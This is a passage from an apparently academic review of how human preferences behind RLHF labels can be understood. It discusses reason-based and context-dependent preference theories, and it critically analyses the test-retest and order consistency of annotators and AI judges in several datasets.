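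Calling a choice a mistake can make overruling it sound more respectful than it is. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child wants the chocolate, and wanting it isn't an error of reasoning. A developer who withholds praise from someone who wants it may be in the same position as the parent. It would be more candid for the developer to say that the praise is bad for the person than to claim that they don't want it.

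### Replies without an ideal reasoner

Beck tries to save purified preferences by changing what makes them rational. On his account, they are the preferences a person would have if her attitudes fitted together as required by standards of rationality that she herself accepts. The account needs no inner agent, because it doesn't treat these preferences as the output of an ideal process of thought inside her. It also gives her some say in the standards.

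Considered judgement doesn't guarantee a single answer. Suppose an annotator prefers response a to b, b to c, and c to a. She can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences, and each reversal puts a different response at the top. Beck accepts that his account faces challenges, and suggests meeting some of them by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people. This is close to Hausman's view of how economists should use preferences.

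A developer could also stop claiming to find hidden preferences. Economists often have to tidy data to fit a model, for instance by assigning one address to someone with two homes. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation and accept it as long as nobody presents the result as what the person really wanted. By this standard, a developer may adjust labels for length or flattery to get a more useful model, but shouldn't claim that annotators secretly prefer shorter and blunter answers. Beck objects that such adjustments impose the planner's standards on people and so provide little information about what is good for them.

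Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to ways of representing incomplete preferences, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. If the ranges for two responses overlap, the developer can leave them unranked. This would suit the two honest replies to the café owner, since neither has to be judged better.

### Correcting one fact and asking again

In the most modest version of the considered-judgement view, a researcher corrects one stated fact and asks the same person again, without requiring full information or perfect reasoning. For example, the annotator who picked a learns from an accountant that the budget does omit wages, rereads both responses, and picks again. She still decides for herself how much the wages matter, and the researcher observes her second choice instead of guessing what an ideal version of her would say.

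Economists have proposed similar methods. According to Infante and colleagues, Kőszegi and Rabin infer a person's beliefs from his bets, then calculate what he would have chosen if those beliefs had been correct. Bleichrodt and colleagues, whose typical case is a doctor choosing for an unconscious patient, recommend interviews in which people reconsider inconsistent answers. They fall back on statistical corrections when interviews are impossible. When an annotator is available, telling her the fact is simpler than calculating what she would do if she knew it.

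The comparison needs a control group, because some people will change their answer just because they are asked again. Suppose that 200 annotators pick a. The researcher tells 100 of them about the wages, and 60 switch to b. The other 100 answer again without being told, and 15 switch. The correction therefore raises the switching rate by an estimated 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 33 to 57. To estimate how the correction changes P(a ≻ b | x) overall, the researcher would also need to repeat the experiment with people who first picked b.

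The researcher still chooses which fact to correct. Telling annotators that every other café in the street is thriving might push them back towards a. But a critic can check whether a stated fact is true, object that it is one-sided, and run the comparison again with another fact added, which isn't possible with a claim about what people would prefer if they knew everything.

The method works only where someone has a relevant fact wrong, so it would leave the labels on the goldfish poems mostly unchanged. Some people will still pick a after learning about the wages. One user may have already signed the lease and want encouragement for opening day, and the correction gives no reason to call her choice a mistake. A developer who trains the model to warn her anyway is relying on her interests or a standard of honesty, not her preference.

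## Preference as derived from reasons, roles and settings

Suppose a prompt asks for a short announcement that the printer is broken. Response a is a mock obituary for the printer, and response b is a plain notice with directions to the nearest working printer. A woman who writes comedy in the evenings and manages an office during the day would probably pick a for a sketch and b for the office. Her choices differ because a joke that suits a sketch may be out of place in an office, not because she changed her mind or made a mistake.

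Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers conclude that a person's ranking of responses follows from something more basic, such as her reasons or the standards of a role, so it should change when the setting does. On this view, the question of whether she prefers a or b has no answer until someone specifies the setting, and neither more labels nor longer reflection would provide one.

### From properties to a ranking

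Economists usually treat preferences as fixed and given. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2013) sets out to replace this assumption with an account of how preferences form. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) argues that an explanation of someone's choice should mention what she saw in each option, and gives the example of a person who became a teacher and not a banker. Saying that she preferred teaching explains little. A better explanation might be that she saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and banking as a way to make money, and cared more about contributing to society.

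In their model, each option has many properties, and a person attends to only some of them. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat but not whether its label has an even number of letters. Some properties, such as being funny, belong to an option wherever it appears. Others also depend on the setting, such as being the last apple in the basket or being suited to the occasion. The person sees each option as the bundle of properties that it has and that matter to her in that setting. If T(a, c) is the set of properties that response a has in setting c, and M(c) is the set that matters to her there, she sees a as

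a_c = T(a, c) ∩ M(c)

She prefers a to b in that setting if she ranks the bundle a_c above the bundle b_c. Her ranking of bundles is the same in every setting, even though her ranking of responses may vary.

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) describes a simple case in which a person weights each reason and adds up the weights of the reasons that hold for each option. Suppose the woman with the printer gives a weight of 2 to being funny, 1 to being useful and 3 to suiting the occasion. In both settings the obituary is funny and the notice is useful, but the obituary suits only the comedy show and the notice suits only the office.

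| | Comedy show | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary (a) | Funny and suited: 2 + 3 = 5 | Funny: 2 |
| Plain notice (b) | Useful: 1 | Useful and suited: 1 + 3 = 4 |

She picks a for the show and b for the office, although she gives the same three properties the same weights in both places. Only the facts about what suits the occasion differ. If she gave suitability a weight below 1, she would pick a, the obituary, in the office too. A reward model that gives each response one score per prompt can't reproduce both of her choices unless the prompt mentions the setting.

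### Another explanation of the same reversal

The setting might instead change what she cares about. Perhaps she cares only about humour when she writes for the show and only about usefulness at the office. Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with two dinner guests choosing from a basket of two small apples and one big banana. Pauline always cares about politeness, so, like Sen's guest, she avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and picks a small apple. William does the same until someone adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana.

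A developer who wants to predict labels on new responses needs to know whether the woman is more like Pauline or William. Suppose a third announcement, an obituary that ends with directions to a working printer, is funny and useful but still unsuited to the office. If she always cares about all three properties, she prefers the plain notice at the office by 4 to 3. If she cares only about usefulness there, she finds the two equally good.

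Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects are usually like William's case, while norm-following is usually more like Pauline's. Choices alone often fit both explanations, so Dietrich and List recommend using other evidence, including people's own accounts of their reasons. They think people may know which properties they are attending to without knowing what in the setting made them do so. An annotator could then report that she picked the notice for its usefulness without realising that an earlier example had put her in a practical frame of mind.

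Like Bossert and Suzumura's norms, the model can explain too much if researchers may invent any property, such as "being the obituary in an office". Dietrich and List therefore allow only properties that could plausibly matter to people.

With a sensible list, a developer can try to predict choices in settings annotators have never judged. If the woman picks plain notices at the office, she will probably pick them at a hospital too, as long as the two settings are alike in every respect that affects what she cares about and what suits the occasion. Dietrich and List prove that such predictions are correct if her reasons carry over to the new settings, but a developer can't establish that from labels collected in the old ones.

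Reasons can explain a preference without justifying it. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a policymaker favours invading an oil-producing country because the invasion would make oil cheap. This is his actual reason, but it is not a good one. Their mathematics can describe either the preferences that follow from a person's actual reasons or those that would follow from good reasons. Researchers who apply similar ideas to AI differ in the same way, as some explain what people find appropriate and others propose what an AI system should do.

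### How people come to find a response appropriate

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) explains why the obituary suits one setting and not the other by how people react to each other. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything a person says or does that conveys approval or disapproval, such as a laugh or a frown. Behaviour becomes a norm when strangers across a large group conventionally approve of it, or disapprove of the alternative. Office workers might expect plain notices because colleagues have frowned at jokes about broken equipment, and newcomers learn the norm from those reactions.

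Whether a response is appropriate depends on the speaker's role as well as the place. Leibo and colleagues describe someone who jokes at her own father's expense. If a friend agrees too heartily that her father is terrible, onlookers may think the friend has gone too far, because only she has the right to criticise her father. When a user tells the same joke to a language model, the model is in the friend's position, and a response that would be funny from the user's sister may be rude from the model.

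People follow some norms that they can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. This is a reason to collect comparisons even when a developer has written guidelines, since annotators may recognise that a joke is unsuitable without being able to name the rule it breaks.

Leibo and colleagues model people as if they asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Unlike Dietrich and List, they don't assume a fixed ranking of bundles. Tastes can come from the same process. Someone who remembers many happy hours listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it. Leibo and colleagues accept that a utility-based theory could fit the same facts, and claim only that theirs is simpler.

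On one view, human feedback is a form of sanctioning, from which AI systems can learn the norms of different groups. If so, an annotator who rejects a humorous obituary written as an office announcement may be expressing disapproval of jokes in such announcements, even if this one made her laugh. Her label is then useful only if she knows the norms of the place where the announcement will appear. Someone who has never worked in an office may be a poor guide to what suits one, even if she reports her own taste honestly.

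Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps that run the same language model, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. A user who opens the comedy app accepts its norms, so she has little reason to complain about a joke. They argue that a single standard meant to please everyone in every setting would please nobody. They think many current systems already talk like customer-service representatives in every setting, and they would prefer a variety of systems that communities can customise.

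Norms are not always good. People once considered slavery appropriate, and women today still get more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work because others expect them to accept. If annotators reliably pick a response, their labels may show that it conforms to a norm, but not that the norm is fair.

### Why pairs and lists can disagree

Suppose we want to know how Alice ranks an apple, a banana and some chocolate. We can ask her to choose between two at a time, or to put all three in order. Leibo and colleagues write that both methods would give the same answer if she were fully rational, but that in practice they are very unlikely to. Part of the reason is that people tend to favour items at the beginning and end of a list.

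An example from Dietrich and List suggests a further reason, which is that each pair can bring different properties to mind. A buyer compares three cars:

- A Hummer, which is fast and big.
- A Beetle, which is fast and environmentally friendly.
- A hybrid, which is big and environmentally friendly.

When she has all three properties in mind, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle and the Beetle to the hybrid. But suppose that when she compares two cars, she thinks only of the properties on which they differ. The Beetle and the hybrid differ in speed and size, and she puts speed first. The hybrid and the Hummer differ in speed and environmental impact, and she puts the environment first. The Hummer and the Beetle differ in size and environmental impact, and she puts size first. She therefore picks the Beetle over the hybrid, the hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle.

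Fixed weights couldn't produce this cycle because they put all the options on a single scale, but Dietrich and List's more general model allows it. If annotators behave like this buyer, they may give a consistent order when asked to rank four responses at once, but produce cycles when shown the six possible pairs.

### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more concerned with how an AI system should behave than with how people judge it. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. They think learning a reward function makes sense for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, but not for a general assistant, because users' preferences change and can conflict from one setting to the next.

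Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to judge a specialised system by criteria for its task or role, and a general assistant by the ideal of a good assistant. They say everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards. Suppose everyone in an office except one new colleague enjoys jokes at his expense. Leibo and colleagues could explain why annotators from that office pick a response that mocks him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably give him a say in the standard, and he would have little reason to accept one that allows the jokes.

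They also criticise developers for confusing a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. An annotator asked which response is less offensive may correctly pick b even though she would rather have a. Her label is good evidence about offensiveness, but if a developer adds it to a general preference dataset, the reward model will be trained as if she preferred b overall.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and a research agenda rather than as a decisive argument for any one claim. It gives a reason to write down standards for each role, but no evidence that models trained on such standards serve people better than models trained on labels.

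### Putting reasons into the data

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the companies, markets and governments that shape AI systems. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so the later one isn't independent support for the earlier.

Edelman and colleagues object to preference rankings mainly because rankings leave out why people prefer things. A ranking that places someone's career above her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or has given in to pressure from others. It also can't record that she values honesty because honesty makes trust possible. Written principles, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, can include reasons, but developers then rely on language models to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues warn of automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

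Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which are structured representations of values and norms. These models would limit what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without deciding which values people should hold. They want the models to separate values from fads and addictions, represent shared norms and social roles, and apply values in new situations. An assistant might then work out that a user who asks about her health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

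One of their arguments applies directly to preference data. The number of possible comparisons is infinite, so a developer has to choose which ones to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, she might ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind. But she can't choose suitable cases without some idea of what integrity is. Even a developer who claims only to record preferences therefore relies on a view of what people might value.

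Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They cite early projects as signs that it can work, but it is far less developed than training on labels.

### Disputed standards and unwilling users

People disagree about standards as well as responses. Two managers can both claim to know what suits an office, yet one may think a joke about the printer is good for morale while the other thinks it wastes everyone's time.

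Dietrich and List reply that their model can at least identify the source of such a disagreement. If the first manager doesn't care whether an announcement suits the occasion, he prefers the obituary by 2 to 1, and his colleague can argue that suitability should matter to him. If he cares about all three properties but gives humour a weight of 5, he prefers the obituary by 5 to 4. The managers then have to argue about how much humour matters, and Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change such weights.

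Leibo and colleagues don't expect everyone to agree. They think societies hold together because they have ways to settle or avoid conflict, and that separate AI systems could let communities with different norms live side by side. They admit that some people will object to the existence of apps whose norms they dislike, and separate systems wouldn't end those disputes.

Someone also has to set the standards. Leibo and colleagues accept that every decision about a shared system creates winners and losers, and they would divide the authority to make those decisions. Users could adjust their own systems, communities and app developers could set norms for their apps, companies could shape the underlying models, and governments could set limits for all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on agreement among the people affected. Both proposals require a decision about who belongs to a community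 or has a stake in a system, and whoever makes that decision can influence the resulting standard.

A role can also override what the user wants. Suppose a man opens the technical support app because his phone has deleted his holiday photos, and would like a joke to cheer him up. If the standard for support allows only plain instructions, he won't get one. Leibo and colleagues could reply that he can open the comedy app or change his settings, which is a good answer as long as he has those options.

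The woman with the café plan is a harder case, because she wants praise but a good adviser would probably mention the missing wages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that being a good assistant includes respecting a user's wishes. That is plausible, but people would then disagree about how much respect the role requires.

### What the probability could still mean

P(a ≻ b | x) is conditioned on the prompt but not the setting. Some defenders of this view may therefore say that the probability has no definite meaning until someone specifies the setting, for instance by giving it to the reward model as another input. Leibo and colleagues define a person's preference relative to a piece of information, such as the fact that Alice is allergic to apples. Suppose that 95% of people would pick the obituary for a comedy show and 10% would pick it for an office. If half the annotators imagine the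 show and half imagine the office, about 53% of labels will favour the obituary, which is the wrong estimate for both settings.

The labels could also serve as evidence about a standard. The developer would name a role, such as support agent, and ask annotators which response a good support agent would give. If 90% pick b, the developer learns that most of them think b meets the standard better, but not whether most of them would rather read it.

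This changes whom the developer should ask. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a definition in which the probability concerns a person drawn at random from society. Experienced support staff and their customers may be better judges of technical support than such a person. Disagreement also means something different. If 30 out of 100 people pick the other response, they may have misunderstood the standard or belong to a community with a different one, or the standard may not cover the point.

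Naming the setting won't always determine which response people prefer. Suppose both goldfish poems suit a child's birthday card equally well. People may still split seven to three because some like couplets and others don't. Edelman and colleagues list tastes among the signals that a model should distinguish from values, which may be right for a policy on harmful speech. But if both poems suit the card, taste may be the only basis for choosing between them, and the developer will have to ask people which one they like.

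## Do people give the same answer when asked again or asked differently

Suppose a developer asks an annotator which of two goldfish poems she likes better, then asks her again a few days later. If she places a stable value on each poem, her answers should usually match, especially if she values one far more than the other. If she has no view, they should match about half the time. If her preference depends on the setting, she may switch because the setting has changed. Few datasets allow this comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same response twice.

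### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, tested whether people give the same answer when asked again. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and said which they would rather receive. They could rate one as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

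They favoured the same response both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called it slightly better.

These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if we accounted for all the answers coming from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is 15 percentage points, but its interval runs from about −7 to 37.

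If the gap is real, it fits random utility, because noise is less likely to overturn a large difference in value. It also fits the view that people form preferences on the spot. Someone who thinks of ten points in favour of a and one in favour of b will probably think of more points for a than for b next time. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, by contrast, students felt just as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others. Confidence may therefore help to predict whether someone will express the same preference when asked the same question again, but not when asked a different one.

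The rate also depends on how we count ties. All 75 first answers favoured one response, so a second answer of "about the same" counts as a change, even though moving there from "slightly better" is a small one. In the study's main data, people answered "about the same" in 18% of comparisons. If they did so as often in the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie and only 10 or 11 were reversals. Among people who picked a side both times, about 83% would then have picked the same side.

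Participants judged answers to their own questions, so they were more like shoppers than most annotators are. But someone who had solved her problem since the first session may have wanted something different from an answer in the next one. People who think preferences depend on the setting wouldn't call her inconsistent if she changed her answer.

Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 pairs. Dropping slight preferences makes sense if they are mostly guesses. But they would still be useful if everyone who gave one favours one response and sometimes picks the other by mistake, because 58.6% agreement would then mean that people pick the response they favour about 71% of the time.

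### Two explanations of 68%

Suppose that people can only answer a or b, and that each person's answers on different days are independent. An agreement rate of 68% could then mean that everyone has a favourite and picks it with probability 0.8. Each person would pick the favourite twice with probability 0.64 and the other response twice with probability 0.04, which adds up to 0.68. The same rate would arise if 36 people in a hundred had a firm preference and the other 64 chose at random with equal probability. All 36 would repeat their answer, and so would 32 of the others on average.

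Asking a third time can't separate these explanations. Three answers form three pairs, and either all three pairs match or exactly one does. With 68% of pairs matching, the share of people who give the same answer all three times must be (3 × 0.68 − 1) / 2, or 52%, whatever the mix of people. Converse could learn something from a third interview because he wanted to know whether opinions were drifting over time.

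A fourth answer does help.

| | Everyone picks a favourite 80% of the time | 36% are firm, 64% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Three answers match | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Four answers match | 41.1% | 44.0% |
| Four answers split three to one | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Four answers split evenly | 15.4% | 24.0% |

A researcher who looked only at how often all four answers match would need about 2,300 comparisons, each answered four times, to tell 41.1% from 44.0% reliably. If she also counted how often the answers split 2-2 and 3-1, she would need only 120 to 130.

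Which explanation is right matters to a developer who wants to clean a dataset by discarding every label that changes when the question is repeated. If everyone has a favourite, this works well, and the share of labels that match the person's favourite rises from 80% to 94%. If most people choose at random, the share of labels that come from people with a firm preference rises only from 36% to 53%, and the remaining labels are random choices that happened to be the same both times.

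Why people change their answers also affects how accurate a reward model can be. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and describes this as close to the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. If some of the people who stated strong preferences always give the same answer and the rest choose between the two responses at random, 73.9% is the best any model can do. If each person instead has a favourite and picks it with the same probability as everyone else, that probability is about 0.85, and a model that always identified the favourite would be right 85% of the time.

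Both explanations are extreme cases, and a real population probably lies between them. The assumption that repeated answers are independent may also be wrong. If people remembered and repeated a fifth of their earlier answers, the rest would need to match only 60% of the time for overall agreement to reach 68%, and people with a favourite would pick it with probability 0.72 instead of 0.8. A real change of mind between sessions would have the opposite effect, making people look less decided than they were on either day.

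### Asking different people in different orders

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated each comparison with a different person and the two answers in reverse order. Twenty graduate students judged answers to a sample of 50 questions, with six answers and therefore 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, six language models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, a single capable model wrote all six, much as one model writes all the responses when a developer is training it.

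The two students reached conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement is an unreliable gold standard. They may be right, but the experiment can't show whether the students disagreed because they have different tastes, because they saw different orders, or because either of them would have answered differently on another day.

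Agreement between people sets a rough minimum for how often individuals would repeat their own answers. If people are assigned to comparisons at random and each person's answers vary independently from one occasion to the next, people agree with themselves, on average, at least as often as they agree with each other. Under those assumptions, these students would have repeated their own answers at least 85% of the time on easy pairs and 67% on hard ones. Haste is not an obvious explanation for the conflicts, since graduate-level annotators spent an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one.

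The result for easy comparisons supports the view that people have stable values, because it would be surprising for different people to agree so often if they based their verdicts on whatever happened to come to mind. The result for hard comparisons is consistent with every account.

Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change to form a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 for easy questions and 6.5 for hard ones. Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, which accounts for 2.2 changes on easy questions and 5.0 on hard ones. Cycles can therefore explain at most about 1.5 changes per hard question and almost none per easy one. This is mildly encouraging for developers who give each response a single score, although a ranking that fits a group needn't fit any one member.

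A researcher who has the same person judge a pair in both orders still needs to know how often people change their answers when the order stays the same. In the earlier example of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, 30 people in a hundred switched poems when the order changed. But if 32% of answers change over three days anyway, the order may not have caused those switches. Suppose that 32% of people switch when the order stays the same and 40% switch when it is reversed. Reversing the order then adds eight percentage points, so a developer who attributed all 40% to order would overestimate its effect fivefold.

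The order of the answers sways some AI judges, which many developers now use in place of people. When Feng and colleagues reversed the order of two answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave conflicting verdicts on 76.2% of pairs. Picking at random among a win, a loss and a tie would produce conflicts 67% of the time, so noise can't fully explain the conflicts. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave conflicting verdicts on 25.3% of pairs.

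### Steady totals

Pooled results can be very reproducible even if individual people's answers aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in a language model's responses. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The split-half reliability, which is 1 when the halves agree perfectly, was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't.

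This is reassuring for anyone using P(a ≻ b | x) to forecast future labels. But it doesn't show that individuals would repeat their answers, because a 70% share for a is equally steady whether each person picks a 70% of the time or 70% of people always pick a.

### Repeated scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, both of which use scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people held conversations with language models and scored the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness, without seeing any responses. The researchers found cases where the same person had scored two similar items, and called a case inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

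Both counts include differences that are reasonable. Of the 136 cases in PRISM, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 70, someone gave different scores to different responses to the same prompt, as anyone who preferred one of them should. In 44 of the 65 cases with identical responses, the same model wrote both.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected the scores to differ for four of the pairs. In one of those four, both prompts ask for a story about children tormenting a cat, but the second asks for much more graphic detail. Across the four pairs, annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The paper's appendix counts these cases as consistent, but the main text includes them in the 240 it counts as inconsistent.

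The three remaining pairs provide a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%). In one pair, both prompts ask how to reverse-engineer an app, one for a security researcher and the other for someone studying penetration testing. About 22% of annotators changed their score by more than 30 points between these two prompts, but the average score moved by only 1.1 because the increases and decreases cancelled out.

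This supports the view that people construct their judgements from whatever the wording brings to mind, but not conclusively, because the wordings may not be quite equivalent. In the first version, the user says that the researcher will not exploit any weaknesses, while in the second the user asks for detailed steps. An annotator who scores them differently may be responding to a difference in the user's apparent intent. That would be consistent with the view that preferences follow from reasons and settings.

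### The median annotator in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. Both figures could be correct for the same 683 cases if the more consistent annotators supplied most of them. But according to the appendix, 26.55% of annotators had any inconsistency before the researchers widened their search, and the median rate would be zero if fewer than half of the annotators were ever inconsistent.

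The 56.4% is close to the rate in a much larger set in the appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 cases were inconsistent. The researchers matched these cases by the similarity of their prompts. PRISM participants scored answers from up to four models to the same opening message, so most of the matches are probably different answers to a single prompt. If so, the median mainly reflects how often people score different answers differently, and it doesn't support the claim that the typical annotator contradicts herself more than half the time.

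### The 44 identical repeats

In the remaining 44 cases, a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The classification adds little because the researchers based it partly on whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. By that criterion, all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were almost certain to count as non-attitudes.

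Some of the swings may also arise because a person's score for an answer depends on the other answers available, as the choice of Sen's dinner guest depends on the menu. PRISM participants saw the answers to an opening message side by side, and their scores determined which model they went on talking to. Someone who gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a score of 10 may have liked another greeting on the screen much more. On another day, the same person may have given this greeting 100 because it was the best available.

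### Dropping the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. For this analysis, they define inconsistency without using repeats. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and counted annotators as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme compared with a random selection of their own scores.

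Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to very harmful, so an annotator who reads them carefully may give them very different scores. Someone who gives every privacy prompt 90 or more looks consistent because all their scores are near the top of the scale. This could partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive.

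To test the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict for 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%. The reported 18.6% would fit if the analysis used only about 91 prompts, or if it added the 17 and the 11 together.

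Either way, there is no comparison with a random half of the annotators. Using a random half would also change some verdicts, since a few different people can change the verdict on a prompt near the middle of the scale. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters for close cases, but not how much of the change comes from removing people without real preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is too few to screen individuals reliably. If a developer used 20 and kept only annotators who gave the same answer both times on at least 14, about 6% of those who chose by coin toss would pass, and 47% of those whose true rate of repeating an answer is 68%, the rate in the memory study, would fail.

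### Scores and choices

The PRISM and PluriHarms findings are about scores, and a person's scores can change while her ranking stays the same. An annotator might give goldfish poems a and b scores of 80 and 70 on Monday, when she is in a good mood, and 50 and 40 on Thursday. Both scores fall by 30 points, but she prefers poem a on both days. Shared changes like this cancel when we subtract one score from the other, and Thurstone's complete law allows for them through its correlation term.

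People may also use different criteria when they score responses than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with pairwise choices about 60% of the time. People tended to rate denser responses higher but to favour accuracy when comparing two responses. This resembles the reversals between choosing and pricing that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, and it supports the view that the way a developer asks helps to create the answer.

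The 60% disagreement probably includes many cases in which one method produced a tie and the other a winner, because two unrelated sets of answers would disagree only about half the time if a and b were the only possible verdicts. Someone who rates both responses 5 out of 7 and then picks one when she has to choose hasn't contradicted herself.

The format also affected which model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on pairwise choices beat models trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but not when it used ratings. A developer can't use an evaluation to determine which format is right, because the evaluation also has to use a format.

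Feng and colleagues compared AI judges' separate scores with their pairwise verdicts. GPT-5-Chat's scores and verdicts agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs but only 41.5% of hard ones. When developers replace human comparisons with scores from an AI judge, the change of format may therefore alter the ranking, though these figures aren't evidence about people.

Some judgements about text are more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When annotators rated some pairs again with the order reversed, every rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, since random ratings would meet it about half the time, but the result suggests that people can describe two responses in much the same way twice. Deciding which response is better may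 be less stable than describing them.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually choose a model of how people answer and fit it to the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer as a chosen model assumes. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and compared short segments of play.

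A person can sensibly judge a segment by the points the driver earns in it or by how far the driver falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the driver in segment a heads straight for a large prize but doesn't reach it, while the driver in segment b collects a small coin and turns into a dead end. Someone who counts points prefers b, and someone who judges the quality of play prefers a, even if both care about the same prizes.

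Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people's choices to follow one of these rules more closely. They showed participants the quantities that the rule uses, trained them to apply it, or changed the wording of the question. All three significantly affected people's choices.

Defenders of stable values can accept this result, because what people wanted in the game stayed the same and only the way they turned it into an answer changed. The result is more awkward for anyone who thinks that preferring a response is just choosing it. On that view, the training changed people's preferences, although it was meant to leave their goals alone.

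The researchers had set the value of every prize in the experiment, so they could check whether the new answers were better evidence of what participants were trying to achieve. Developers of language models can't make this check, because nobody knows the true value of, for example, a rhyme. If a developer trains annotators to answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the model will fit their labels better, but the improved fit is no longer evidence that the model was right about people.

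A milder intervention is to settle the criteria before the comparison. When Feng and colleagues had AI judges write down their criteria for a question and apply them to every pair of answers, conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%. This fits Dietrich and List's suggestion that different pairs can bring different properties to mind. Annotators might become more consistent in the same way, but they could also commit to a poor criterion, such as judging poems by their length, and apply it consistently.

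## What the prompt leaves open

An annotator who picks response a on Monday and response b on Thursday may have imagined a different user each time, since most prompts don't say who is asking or why.

Sen called a value judgement "basic" if the person who makes it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) quote this definition in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* and suggest that many, perhaps most, comparisons of responses call for non-basic judgements. The better answer to a technical question may depend on the user's education, and the better answer to an etiquette question on where the user lives. They note that annotators who choose between two responses sometimes agree only about 65% of the time, and suggest unstated context as one possible explanation.

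Few judgements about responses hold in all circumstances. Even the preference for a correct drug dose over a wrong one has exceptions, since a teacher writing a multiple-choice exam needs some wrong doses too.

### Patients and doctors

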